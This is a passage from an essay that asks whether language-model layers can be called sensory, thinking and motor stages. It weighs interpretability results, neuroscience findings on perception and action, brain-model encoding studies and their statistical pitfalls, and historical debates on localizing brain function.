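Near its minimum, the loss (the training measure of prediction error) grows roughly with the square of the error, so if the layers act as an ensemble, the part of the loss due to limited depth should fall as 1/ℓ. Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained at many widths and depths, and found an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. The updates of neighbouring layers also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which would be unexpected if the layers followed a smooth path.

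The ensemble explanation is not certain, because small networks that the team trained to imitate a smooth process also had an exponent near 1 until they had trained for long enough. But it does help explain why replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer was harmful in Sun's experiments, which is surprising if middle layers make similar updates. The copies repeat the same error instead of cancelling it, and keep pushing the stream in that one layer's usual direction.

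*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025), a study inspired by neuroscience, also supports continuity. In Llama 3.1 8B, the values of a typical stream entry before and after each half-layer had a correlation above 0.8, even in early layers. When the researchers moved the stream to an artificial position in an early layer, the following layers tended to pull it back toward its usual path. When they shifted it in later layers, it also moved systematically afterward, but not toward its original position. They call this result preliminary and did not test whether the correction restores the model's answer.

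Some models have more uniform middle layers than others. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) finds that redundant layers are concentrated in one region in some model families and spread across the depth in others. Distinct layers at the two ends are more consistent across models than any boundary between them.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

If the middle layers did the thinking, harder problems might be expected to need more of them. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed:

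change = |c − c′| / |c|

Here c is the later layer's normal contribution and c′ is its contribution after the skip. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half changed later contributions considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although second-half layers mattered about as much to the prediction as first-half layers. The second-half layers seem to make many fairly independent adjustments to the next-token scores.

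This is good evidence for a division near the middle, and the size and direction of contributions changed at about the same depth. But it separates the layers into only two parts, and the split falls inside what would be the workspace in Anthropic's scheme for Claude.

Harder math problems did not shift the important layers deeper, and neither did factual questions with more steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same for tasks ranging from common sense to a high-school math contest. Training can change this. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) studied GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on a task about relations. Models fine-tuned without a constraint to preserve their general language ability used more layers to combine information on harder examples, and reached plausible answers in earlier layers on easy ones.

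A model can still carry out steps in order without using more layers for a longer problem. Claude's intermediate answers are evidence of such an order. The results from Llama and Qwen count instead against a thinking stage that uses more layers for longer problems.

### The classical sandwich

Neuroscientists and philosophers dispute the sequence of perception, thought and action even in the brain. The philosopher Susan Hurley called the standard view the "classical sandwich" in *Consciousness in Action* (1998), with perception and action as the bread and cognition as the filling.

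Hurley thought this view confuses the distinction between input and output with the one between perceiving and acting. Input and output are directions in which signals travel through a nervous system. Perceiving and acting are things a whole person or animal does, and each may depend on signals travelling in both directions. For example, when someone whose eye muscles are paralysed tries to look to the right, the scene can seem to shift to the right, though the image on the retina has not moved. What they see depends partly on the command to move their eyes, which is an output.

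Hurley proposed that the mind may instead consist of many loops running side by side, each going from sensing through movement and the environment back to sensing. One loop might keep an animal upright while another steers it toward food. Dividing the brain into "perception" and "cognition" would then cut through every loop without separating one loop from another. The equivalent in a neural network would be several processes running in parallel through every layer, and dividing the layers by depth would miss them.

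In 2007, the neuroscientist Paul Cisek proposed the affordance competition hypothesis. An affordance is an action that the surroundings make possible, such as grasping a cup. In Cisek's account, the brain begins to prepare several possible movements at once. These compete while information about their value is still arriving, and the outcome is the decision. On the classical view, by contrast, an animal identifies what is in front of it, decides what to do and then plans the movement.

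Cisek and John Kalaska had found evidence for this in monkeys in 2005. They showed each monkey two possible reach targets, and only later gave a colour cue that identified the correct one. During the wait, cells in the premotor cortex signalled both directions. After the cue, activity for the correct reach grew and activity for the other faded. The monkeys had started preparing to move before the decision, which is inconsistent with a strict sequence of perceiving, thinking and then acting.

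Prediction neurons in language models are a loose parallel, since they start to promote candidates for the next token while other layers are still adding information. But competing plans for action in the brain can inhibit each other back and forth, which can't happen within a single forward pass.

### A map of one decision across the brain

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (International Brain Laboratory, Nature, 2025) reports recordings from 621,733 neurons in 139 mice, made with 699 probes across 279 brain areas. About 75,700 of these neurons passed the strictest tests that the signal came from a single cell. Twelve laboratories used the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. The patch was sometimes faint or absent, and for stretches of trials it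 appeared more often on one side, so a mouse could do better by learning which side was more likely.

Signals about the stimulus appeared briefly in the classical visual areas, then reached areas in the midbrain and hindbrain, where activity built up gradually and also reflected the choice. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere in the brain.

A companion paper in Nature, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025), found the mouse's expectation about which side the stimulus would appear on in 20 to 30 percent of brain areas, including the thalamic relay for vision and the primary visual cortex. The expectation was therefore already present at the sensory stage, although a strict perceive-think-act sequence would place it in the middle stage.

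Visual areas still respond to the patch first, so there is some order in the map. The map also shows only correlations. A movement signal in a visual area might be a copy of the movement command or a result of the animal's changing posture, and it might not affect the choice. Even so, the signals for perceiving, deciding and acting overlap so much that it is hard to draw boundaries between them. A researcher who used only probes could easily put some of these areas in all three groups.

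### One pass and many tokens

A network might fit the perceive-think-act sandwich better than a brain does. A single forward pass has no feedback, so Hurley's objection is much weaker when applied to one pass that produces one token.

A language model's "sensory" and "motor" layers both run throughout reading and writing, not in the separate periods their labels suggest. When the model reads a prompt of 500 tokens, it usually runs every layer at all 500 positions. The last layers can produce scores for the next token at each position, but only the scores at the final position are needed to begin the reply. Once the model starts to write, its "sensory" layers process each token it has just produced.

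What passes from one position to the next also depends on depth. Layer 10 at a new token can use attention to read what the first nine layers computed at earlier tokens. It cannot read what layer 70 computed there, except through the token that the program selected. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one token carries at most

log₂(128,000) ≈ 17 bits

The stream in the 70-billion-parameter version has 8,192 entries. The early layers at the next position therefore have access to almost none of what the late layers compute.

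Csordás and colleagues tested how much the late layers affect later positions. They skipped a layer only for the tokens up to a chosen point and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. This is one of the better arguments for calling the late layers "motor", because most of what they do serves the current output. The text was fixed, though, so the experiment did not measure how late layers affect later positions by influencing the choice of the next word.

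That route is important when a model reasons in writing. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* compared Qwen models with versions trained to write long chains of reasoning, and found no significant increase in the number of layers they used effectively. Their better results must therefore come largely from something else, and the written steps are an obvious candidate. Each step becomes input, so a result from the top layers can influence the bottom layers one token later. Much of the thinking then takes place over many cycles of reading and writing rather than in any single band of layers.

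This is closer to Hurley's loops than to the sandwich, though the environment in her loops does more than return the animal's own output. A model that writes out a calculation reads back exactly the tokens it wrote, but when it runs a program and reads the error message, its next action depends on text it did not write.

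## Correspondence: matching layers to brain areas

A "sensory" layer should resemble sensory cortex more than the rest of the brain. Since 2014, researchers have tested such expectations by presenting the same pictures or sentences to a brain and a network and comparing their activity. They usually use an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from the activations of one layer. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans, and 22 of the studies used encoding models.

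### How an encoding model works

Suppose a volunteer reads 1,000 sentences in a scanner. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of nerve activity, in small cubes of the brain called voxels. Each voxel yields a list y of 1,000 responses, one per sentence. The researcher runs the same sentences through a language model and saves the activations of one layer as a table X, with 1,000 rows and one column for each entry of the residual stream, perhaps 4,000 columns.

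The next step is to find a weight for each column, so that the weighted sum of a sentence's activations comes close to the voxel's response. With more columns than sentences, an ordinary regression would fit the noise perfectly and predict new sentences badly. Researchers therefore use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights:

ŵ = the w that minimizes |y − Xw|² + α|w|²

The first term is the error and the second is the penalty. The researcher picks the α that predicts best within the training data. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, fitted the weights on 80 percent of their stimuli, predicted the responses to the other 20 percent, and repeated this until they had left out each fifth once. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the recorded responses to stimuli left out of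 the fitting. (Blood flow lags several seconds behind nerve activity, so studies of continuous speech have to allow for the delay.)

Even a perfect model would score below 1, because the same sentence never produces exactly the same response twice. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best possible score. If a voxel's responses to two readings of the same sentences correlate at ρ, and the noise in the two readings is unrelated, a model that exactly predicted the repeatable part of the response would correlate with a single reading at √ρ. With ρ = 0.25, the ceiling is 0.5, so a layer that scores 0.42 reaches 84 percent of it.

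Finally, the researcher repeats this for every layer, labels each voxel or brain area with the best-scoring layer, and draws a map of the labels.

An encoding model is a kind of probe, with a brain response as the property to predict. A high score therefore supports the content claim that the layer's activity contains information that varies with the activity of that brain area. Like any probe result, it doesn't show that the network uses the information, or that the network and the brain compute it by similar steps. The regression can also use different entries of the residual stream for every voxel, so one layer can score well on two areas that have little in common.

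### Picking a winner among near-ties

Suppose the three layers of a small network score 0.40, 0.42 and 0.41 for one brain area. On the map, the area gets the label "layer 2", although the worst of the three layers has 95 percent of the winner's score. Dividing by the noise ceiling doesn't help, because all three scores have the same ceiling. Two more areas with equally small gaps are enough to make a hierarchy:

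| Brain area | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Label on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 | Layer 1 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.41 | Layer 2 |
| Late | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 | Layer 3 |

In the last column, the order of the layers perfectly matches the order of the areas, but the scores show that any layer predicts any area about equally well.

Gaps this small can easily arise by chance. With 120 test pictures and two layers whose predictions correlate at 0.9, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.04, twice the largest gap in the table. Neighbouring voxels share some of their noise, so the same layer tends to win by chance in adjacent voxels, forming patches that look like anatomical regions. With much more data, a researcher might confirm that gaps of 0.02 are real, but the map would still not show how small they are.

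Picking the best layer also inflates its score, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Ryskina's team reported only the best layer for each brain region, which suits their question of where in the brain the models predict well. The models predicted better in areas that respond consistently to a concept across sentences, pictures and clouds of related words, even where those areas respond weakly to language. A study of which layer matches which area, however, has to report all the layers.

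### The order of the visual areas

Visual signals pass along the ventral stream from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, where many cells respond to whole objects. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and others recorded from V4 and the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys. The top layer of a convolutional network best predicted responses in the inferior temporal cortex, and an intermediate layer best predicted those in V4, although the researchers had optimized the network only to recognize objects. In 2015 Umut Güçlü and Marcel van Gerven used scans of two people to match voxels in the ventral stream to whichever of a network's eight layers best predicted their responses. The matched layers became deeper from V1 onward along the stream.

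This order is harder to attribute to chance than a single best match, because noise is unlikely to follow the anatomy. But part of it could come from the network's architecture. Later stages depend on larger patches of the image in both the brain and a convolutional network, and in the network this is true even before training. Comparing an untrained network with the brain would show how much of the order comes from the architecture alone.

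Soma Nonaka and others (2021) measured the correspondence with a brain hierarchy score, which is high when early layers match early visual areas and late layers match late ones. Among 29 networks, those that were better at recognizing objects tended to have lower scores. This is the opposite of what one would expect if a brain-like order were the best way to recognize objects.

Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love (2022) tested whether brain activity could replace the activity of the network layer it supposedly matched. They translated a brain area's activity into the layer's format, substituted it for the layer's own activity and ran the rest of the network. If V1 corresponds to an early layer, inserting its activity there should produce correct answers. In three data sets, activity from every area along the ventral stream, including the early ones, worked best in later layers. Early visual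 areas evidently carry information about the object's category, and the timing of their activity suggests that later areas send it back to them. The test favors late layers, because errors in the translation have fewer steps in which to grow. But it is much stricter than a correlation, since the inserted activity has to produce the right decision.

Ghislain St-Yves and others (2023) trained networks directly on brain data to predict activity in V1 to V4. One network had a single chain of layers for all four areas, and the other had a separate branch for each area. Both predicted the activity accurately, but only the single chain learned a hierarchy. Networks with very different organizations can therefore fit these areas well, and an orderly match between layers and areas may reflect the engineer's choice to build a chain.

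In 2022, Jeffrey Bowers and others raised a more general objection, that a network can predict brain activity while relying on different features from the brain. For example, shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs, so a network that relies on texture can predict the activity of a brain that relies on shape. They called for experiments that vary one feature at a time, and argued that networks fail to reproduce many classic findings about human vision. The journal published many replies. James DiCarlo and others proposed adding these classic findings to shared benchmarks open to all models. Tal Golan and others described neural networks as a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of some networks counts against the hypotheses they represent, not against neural network modeling as a whole.

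Both replies are reasonable defenses of neural networks as models of vision, but they give less support to the claim that the layers follow the order of the brain areas. A benchmark that picks the best layer for each area doesn't test whether those layers come in the right order.

*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* describes a direct test of whether the best fit identifies the right model, using 20 vision models and 4.5 million human judgments of which picture is the odd one out. The researchers used each model in turn to generate artificial judgments, then fitted all 20 models to them. The best-fitting model was not always the one that had generated the data. The study used behavior, not brain recordings, but it involved the same kind of flexible linear fit.

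### Deeper layers and later responses

For language, the best evidence that network layers and brain activity follow a similar order comes from timing. Ariel Goldstein and others (2025) used recordings from electrodes on the brain surface of epilepsy patients listening to a 30-minute story. Electrodes can track activity over milliseconds, which fMRI can't. The team fitted encoding models to predict this activity from each layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, at many delays before and after each word. In Broca's area, a language region in the frontal lobe, and in some other language areas, the deeper the layer, the later the activity it predicted best. HealthDay's *Study Finds Human Language Processing Mirrors How AI Understands Words* (2026) told the public that the brain builds meaning step by step, much as large language models do.

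This result gives little support to "sensory" and "motor" as names for layers. The order appeared within single areas, so early and late layers both matched activity in Broca's area, but at different moments. If layers mapped to places, early layers would match the auditory cortex and late layers would match areas further along the pathway.

Late layers could also match later brain activity just because they represent a later word. Early layers mostly represent the word the model has just read, while late layers mostly represent the next one, which a listener hears a few hundred milliseconds later. Any comparison of this kind has to rule out this simpler explanation.

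### Why middle layers fit best

In language studies, the most common finding is that middle layers best predict activity in almost every brain area studied, rather than successive layers matching successive areas. Mariya Toneva and Leila Wehbe reported this in 2019, and most of the later studies that López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed found the same. But LLaMA models fit best in fairly early layers, and OPT models fit best about three quarters of the way through. In two models that take both pictures and text, middle layers matched the higher visual areas and later layers matched the early visual areas, the reverse of the order in Yamins's study.

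One explanation is that the middle layers represent the most general content, as probes and the J-lens suggest, while the early and late layers mostly process tokens, which a listener's brain doesn't use. The middle layers would then be a good match for brain areas that process meaning.

Another explanation is statistical. Intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions a layer's activations vary in, often peaks in the middle layers. The regression can use more independent directions there, whatever they represent. Lin and others, whose work López-Cardona's team reviewed, compared trained models with untrained ones that had vectors of the same length. Under this control, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. However, *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlation between models and brains survives when researchers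 reduce the number of dimensions, and that it is specific to models trained on human language. Vector length therefore can't fully explain the correlation, but it does complicate comparisons between layers and between models.

If the middle layers fit best in nearly every brain area, there is little ordered matching between layers and areas to explain. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough search for such an order in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*. They used scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French, and predicted activity in 416 brain areas from the 12 layers of a multilingual BERT model. In most areas, most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in how well they predicted activity. This was not because the layers were identical, since their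 activations changed steadily from one layer to the next.

The team also mapped which layer fit each brain area best for each language. The maps had no common pattern across languages. Early layers fit best in part of the upper temporal lobe for Mandarin, in frontal areas for English and in occipital areas for French. About nine areas in ten kept the same best layer when the team resampled the listeners, but the listeners in each group had all heard the same recording, so resampling could not remove effects specific to that recording. A map can therefore be stable across listeners without generalizing to another translation of the same book.

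This study may have missed some real differences between layers. The model received only one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average, which limits what the deeper layers can add. Averaging over all the voxels in an area can also hide local differences, and a larger model, Mistral 7B, showed clearer differences in restricted parts of the brain. But neither Mistral nor GPT-2 showed a progression from sensory to association cortex.

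Yang and colleagues also made a comparison that is more informative than a contest between layers. They fitted the English data with the input embedding (layer 0) and layer 12 together, and calculated what each contributed that the other could not:

unique to layer 12 = R²(both) − R²(layer 0 alone)

R² is the share of the variance in the brain responses that the model predicts. Layer 12 made a significant contribution of its own in 46 areas, and layer 0 in none. As far as the brain data can show, layer 12 therefore contains the information in the embedding (layer 0), plus some from the context. This is expected in a residual stream and explains why so many layers score nearly the same.

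### What simple features can explain

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and others compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. In one set, GPT2-XL explained all the variance below the noise ceiling. Untrained models also predicted brain activity well, which led to speculation that the transformer's architecture is itself brain-like. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) and found more mundane explanations.

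The first concerns how researchers split the data. In the main data set, people read passages of three or four sentences, with one scan per sentence. Earlier studies assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence often had neighbours from its own passage in the training set. Scans taken close together resemble each other regardless of the text. Feghhi's team built features that encoded only which scans were close together in the same passage, and nothing about the language. With random splits, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. On a second data set, in which people listened to stories, they explained more than 100 times as much variance.

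The choice of split also reversed the ranking of the layers. The early and late layers of GPT2-XL fit best with random splits, but the middle layers fit best when the team held out whole passages. The two sets of layer scores correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Random splits could therefore have led a researcher to conclude that the early and late layers are the most brain-like. The usual finding that middle layers fit best holds with the better method, at least on this data set.

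The second explanation concerns untrained models. Sentence length and position in the passage accounted for 98 percent of what the untrained GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 100 percent in the other. A random network's activations reflect sentence length because the nonlinear function in its first MLP turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average. When researchers sum the activations across a sentence, the total grows with the number of tokens. The activations also reflect position because the model adds a fixed vector for each token position, and even random vectors distinguish one position from another. Part of the score therefore came from the setup of the experiment.

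For the trained model, Feghhi's team added static word vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. Length, place and these vectors together accounted for 81 and 90 percent of what GPT2-XL explained. Word meaning, unlike sentence length, is part of what language users represent. But a static vector comes from a lookup table and needs no layers, so this share of the score can't be evidence for a hierarchy of layers. Yang's study, which held out whole sections of the story, likewise found that static vectors predicted brain activity at least as well as BERT overall.

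In *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to more models, methods and data sets. Position and word rate fully accounted for the scores of untrained models, and performed about as well as trained models. Hadidi and colleagues add that many studies avoid these mistakes. A review of the preprint on the web page *Open reviews* (2025) likewise attributes the problem of random splits to a particular line of papers. The critique therefore removes some of the most cited evidence, but it doesn't refute every comparison of brains and language models.

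### Speaking and listening

If late layers are "motor", they should predict brain activity especially well when a person is speaking. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino, 2026) has data that can be used to test this. It uses brain scans of seven Japanese speakers, taken while they chatted freely with a partner outside the scanner. It runs the transcripts through three language models and fits separate encoding models for speaking and listening.

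Averaged over the cortex, the two curves were much alike, rising from the early layers and peaking in the middle. In the sensorimotor areas, the fit for speaking was high across all layers, and the last layers did not stand out. The only notable rise near the output was in the primary auditory cortex during listening, which is almost the opposite of what the anatomical labels would predict.

The test has a weakness, because the language model was given a transcript in both cases. It never had to choose the speaker's next word, and a transcript contains nothing about moving the lips or tongue. Some of the fit may also come from the length of the utterance, since a layer can predict activity in the motor cortex just by encoding how much the person is saying. When Nakagi and colleagues removed information about different features from the activations, utterance length mattered most around the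 sensorimotor areas for speaking and in auditory areas for listening.

The same removals also showed a difference between layers that would not appear in a best-layer map. For speaking, removing information about which words occurred lowered the average fit of layer 1 in Llama 3.1 by 86 percent, but that of layer 13 by only 42 percent. The early layer predicted brain activity almost entirely through word identity, while other content also contributed to the middle layer's predictions. This supports a content claim about both layers, though the features overlap, so removing one also removes part of the others.

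### Writing code and prose

Karas, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Alignment between Brain Activity and LLM Embeddings during Code Writing*, scanned the brains of 23 students as they typed short pieces of code and answers to essay questions on a specially built keyboard. The researchers gave the question and the text typed so far to six language models, and took activations from eight layers of each. They expected early layers to align better with activity in areas such as the motor cortex, and middle and later layers to align better with activity in frontal and parietal areas.

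Overall fit did not differ significantly between layers in any of the six models. For one model, DeepSeek 6B, the team then took the 10,000 voxels that each layer predicted best and listed the five brain regions that contained the most of them. They measured agreement by dividing the number of regions on all eight lists by the number on at least one. For example, if four regions are on every list and the fifth is always one of two others, agreement is 4/6, or 67 percent. Agreement averaged 66 percent for code and 62 percent for prose.

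Large regions contain more voxels and so tend to appear on every layer's list. After correcting for size, Karas and colleagues found agreement of only about 40 percent for code and 44 percent for prose. That is still substantial, because a region counts only if it appears on every list. Voxels with a clean signal are also more likely to be listed, since any layer would predict them best, so the agreement doesn't prove that the layers have the same content. But the results don't support the expected division between early and late layers. Karas and colleagues suggest that modern models spread their processing across layers instead of working as a pipeline.

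Chen and Sivakumar (2026), in *The Mind's Transformer*, report a sensory-to-association order within a single layer. They compared brain activity with 13 intermediate steps within the layers of 21 language models. Early steps in the attention calculation matched sensory areas best, and later steps in the MLP matched association areas. If this is right, the order repeats in every layer, and "sensory" would refer to early steps in the attention calculation instead of the network's first layers.

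Chen and Sivakumar found that attention queries with rotary embeddings, which mark each token's position, were the best match for 74 percent of the auditory cortex, compared with 8 percent for queries without them. They regard this as biological support for the design. Since position explained so much in Feghhi's analysis, a more ordinary explanation is that the auditory cortex responds to the timing and rhythm of speech, which position partly tracks. Having 13 candidates per layer also creates many more near-ties for the best match.

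### Who did what to whom

An encoding model tests whether information is present, using a regression that can give each activation any weight. Representational similarity analysis compares the activations with brain responses without reweighting them. For every pair of sentences, the researcher measures how similar the two brain patterns are and how similar the two network vectors are, then correlates the two sets of similarities. A high correlation means that the brain and the network group sentences in similar ways.

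Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, used this method on scans of 30 people who read 108 sentences. Many pairs shared most of their words but differed in who did what to whom. In one sentence a cameraman brings equipment to a director, and in another the director brings the cameraman to the equipment. On all 5,778 pairs, every type of model had a positive correlation with the brain, because most pairs differ in their words and any model can detect that. The 918 pairs with similar words gave a different picture:

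| Model of sentence meaning | Average correlation with the language network |
|---|---|
| Average of static word vectors | −0.204 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 |
| Graph of the sentence's structure | 0.047 |
| Separate word vectors for each role | 0.070 |

A negative value means the model treats sentences as similar when the brain treats them as different. Transformers did better than a model that ignores word order, but worse than the two models that represent roles explicitly.

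Language models do have information about who did what to whom. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how similar these pairs were in meaning, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.84. The model with separate vectors for each role even relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles. *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* similarly reports that the overall activity patterns did not reflect these roles, but many attention heads carried the information. So a content claim about roles can be true of a network whose activations are arranged quite differently from the brain's.

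The brain data also need caution, because people's similarity ratings had a near-zero correlation with the brain patterns on the 918 pairs, lower than that of the model with separate vectors for roles. The scans therefore did not simply measure the meaning that readers report.

The study also shows again that the best-matching layer can change with the controls used. On the full set of pairs, layer 2 of Llama 3 matched the brain best. After the researchers controlled for how similar the sentences looked on the screen, the best match was around layer 28. Layer 2 had apparently matched best because of the visual form of the text, which is "sensory" only in the sense that longer sentences fill more of the screen.

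### Training a model to fit the brain badly

Encoding models and similarity analysis don't change the network, so neither can show whether the content it shares with the brain affects its behavior. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tests this by training language models to predict brain activity poorly while still modelling the same text well. These models did worse on tests of language ability, especially on meaning and grammar. This is evidence against the view that brain scores reflect only sentence length, position and other incidental features of the experiment, since losing that information should not make a model much worse at grammar.

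The researchers conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence, but the result also fits a weaker conclusion. Brain activity during reading varies with the meaning and structure of the text, so a model that loses information about them can become bad at predicting that activity. Losing this information would make any system do worse on language tests, even if its parts did not resemble a brain's. The training also changed the whole model. To support a causal claim about a "sensory" layer, a researcher would have to remove only that layer's content that predicts auditory cortex activity, and then find that the model fails at some tasks while others are unaffected.

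## Localization: saying where a function sits

Calling the first layers of a network "sensory" assigns a function to a location. Neuroscientists have argued for two centuries about when this is justified for brains, and most of their arguments also apply to networks.

### Phrenology, Broca and Lashley

Around 1800 the physician Franz Joseph Gall taught that the mind consists of 27 faculties, such as love of offspring and the sense of colour, and that each has its own organ in the brain. He thought that a strong faculty had a large organ, which pushed the skull outward, so the bumps on a person's head revealed their character. This became known as phrenology. The skull doesn't follow the shape of the brain that closely, and Gall relied on cases that fitted his theory. But the idea that different parts of the cortex do different jobs outlasted phrenology.

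The best-known early evidence for localization came from Paris in 1861. The surgeon Paul Broca examined Louis Victor Leborgne, who for about two decades had said little except "tan", although he seemed to understand much of what people told him. Leborgne died within days, and Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe, in what is now called Broca's area. Broca linked this damage to the loss of speech. In 2007 Nina Dronkers and others scanned the preserved brain and found that the damage extended well beyond Broca's area. It ran much deeper than the surface Broca had inspected and included fibres that connect the front of the brain with the back.

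In the first half of the twentieth century, the psychologist Karl Lashley tried to find where rats store memories in the brain. He trained rats to run a maze, removed pieces of their cortex and tested them again. How much they forgot depended on how much cortex he had removed, and hardly at all on which part it came from.

Localizationists can reasonably answer that a rat finds its way through a maze by sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own turns, so it still has other cues after a small cut but fewer after a large one. In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories of events after Scoville had removed the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides. Molaison kept many older memories and, as Milner later found, could still learn new hand skills. "Memory" covered too many abilities to have a single location in the brain.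 "Grammar" or "sensory processing" may also be too broad to locate in one part of a network.

### Reading a scan backwards

A brain scan shows which areas are more active in one task than in another, and it is tempting to reason from the area back to the task. Suppose people solve a puzzle in a scanner, Broca's area becomes active, and the researcher concludes that they were talking to themselves. In 2006 the psychologist Russell Poldrack showed how to check this step, called reverse inference, with Bayes' theorem. Write M for "the task involves language" and A for "the area is active":

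P(M | A) = P(A | M) P(M) / [P(A | M) P(M) + P(A | not M) P(not M)]

The researcher usually knows something about P(A | M), how often language tasks activate the area. To infer language processing from activity, the researcher needs P(M | A), the probability that language is involved when the area is active. That also depends on how often other tasks activate the area and on how likely language was beforehand.

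Poldrack took the numbers from BrainMap, a database of published imaging results in which each entry compares two conditions.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Broca's area active | 166 | 199 |
| Broca's area not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

If language and no language are equally likely beforehand, the calculation is

P(M | A) = 0.191 × 0.5 / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69

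Activity in Broca's area therefore raises the probability of language from 50 to 69 percent. The ratio of the two shares, called the Bayes factor, is about 2.3, which Poldrack considered weak evidence. The 50 percent starting point is also generous, since only 27 percent of the comparisons in the database concerned language. Starting from 27 percent, activity in Broca's area, the area most famous for language, raises the probability of language to only 166 / 365, or 45 percent.

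Localizationists reply that "Broca's area" is the wrong unit. In 2012 Evelina Fedorenko, John Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher reported that it contains a patch that responds selectively to language, right beside tissue that responds to difficult tasks of many kinds. People's brains differ in shape, so the patches don't line up, and a database of coordinates from many people mixes them. As a hypothetical example, if one could count only the language patch, and the share of non-language comparisons that activated it fell from 8.5 to 2 percent, the Bayes factor would rise to about 9.6 and the probability at even odds to 91 percent. The strength of the inference can therefore depend on where the boundary is drawn. Poldrack's argument limits what one can infer from a region as usually drawn, but leaves open whether a better-drawn region is selective.

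The same arithmetic works for a unit in a network. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 prompts through a model, of which 200 test grammar. One unit fires on 160 of the grammar prompts and on 160 of the other 800. It responds to 80 percent of one kind and 20 percent of the other, so the Bayes factor is 4, better than Broca's area. At even odds, its firing makes grammar 80 percent likely. Within the test set, though, half of its firings come from prompts that have nothing to do with grammar. In ordinary text, where perhaps one input in 50 depends on a point of grammar, the figure is

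0.80 × 0.02 / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.98) ≈ 0.075

A researcher who saw only the grammar prompts would call this a grammar unit, but that label would be wrong for more than 90% of its firings.

Several such units together give much stronger evidence than one. If three of them each have a Bayes factor of 4 and their errors are independent, the factors multiply to 64, and all three firing together makes grammar 57 percent likely even in ordinary text. This is why the sum of three neurons could identify "social security" in the Pythia models when no single neuron could. He et al. report that neuroscientists also found that the activity of single neurons often doesn't explain what a system computes.

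### Neural reuse

In 2010 the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argued that a brain area takes part in many functions because the brain builds new abilities from old parts. Broca's area, for example, is known for its role in language but is also active when people prepare movements, recognize actions and imitate them. In a review of 1,469 imaging experiments from eleven domains, such as vision, language and reasoning, Anderson found that a typical region of the cortex was active in about nine of them. On this view, language differs from vision mostly in which regions work together.

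Localizationists can answer Anderson partly as they answer Poldrack. Anderson divided the cortex into several dozen large regions, and a large region can serve nine domains because nine smaller areas within it each serve one. Localizationists can also accept some reuse. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher themselves described areas in the frontal and parietal lobes, now known as the multiple demand network, that respond to almost any difficult task. They claim that such general areas exist alongside specialized ones.

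One version of Anderson's theory is compatible with localization. A region might always perform the same operation, such as putting items in order, and many tasks might need it. The function would then have a location, but researchers would have named it after only one of its uses. Similarly, a network unit found with grammar prompts might track something more basic, such as whether a word is plural, and the model might also use it to count. The grammar label would then be too narrow, even if every experiment behind it were sound.

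### Activity almost everywhere

In 2024, Stephanie Noble and co-authors criticised localization more broadly in a paper whose title is a call "to embrace anti-localizationism". They argue that brain maps show only a small part of the activity involved in a task. A typical study scans few people, applies a strict threshold and colours in only the areas that pass. In a study of 20 people with a threshold of p < 0.001, an area with a true effect of half a standard deviation would pass only about one time in ten, so its absence from the map is weak evidence that it plays no part in the task. In 2012, Javier Gonzalez-Castillo and others scanned three people 100 times each during a simple visual task. With that much data, more than 95 percent of the brain showed activity linked to the task.

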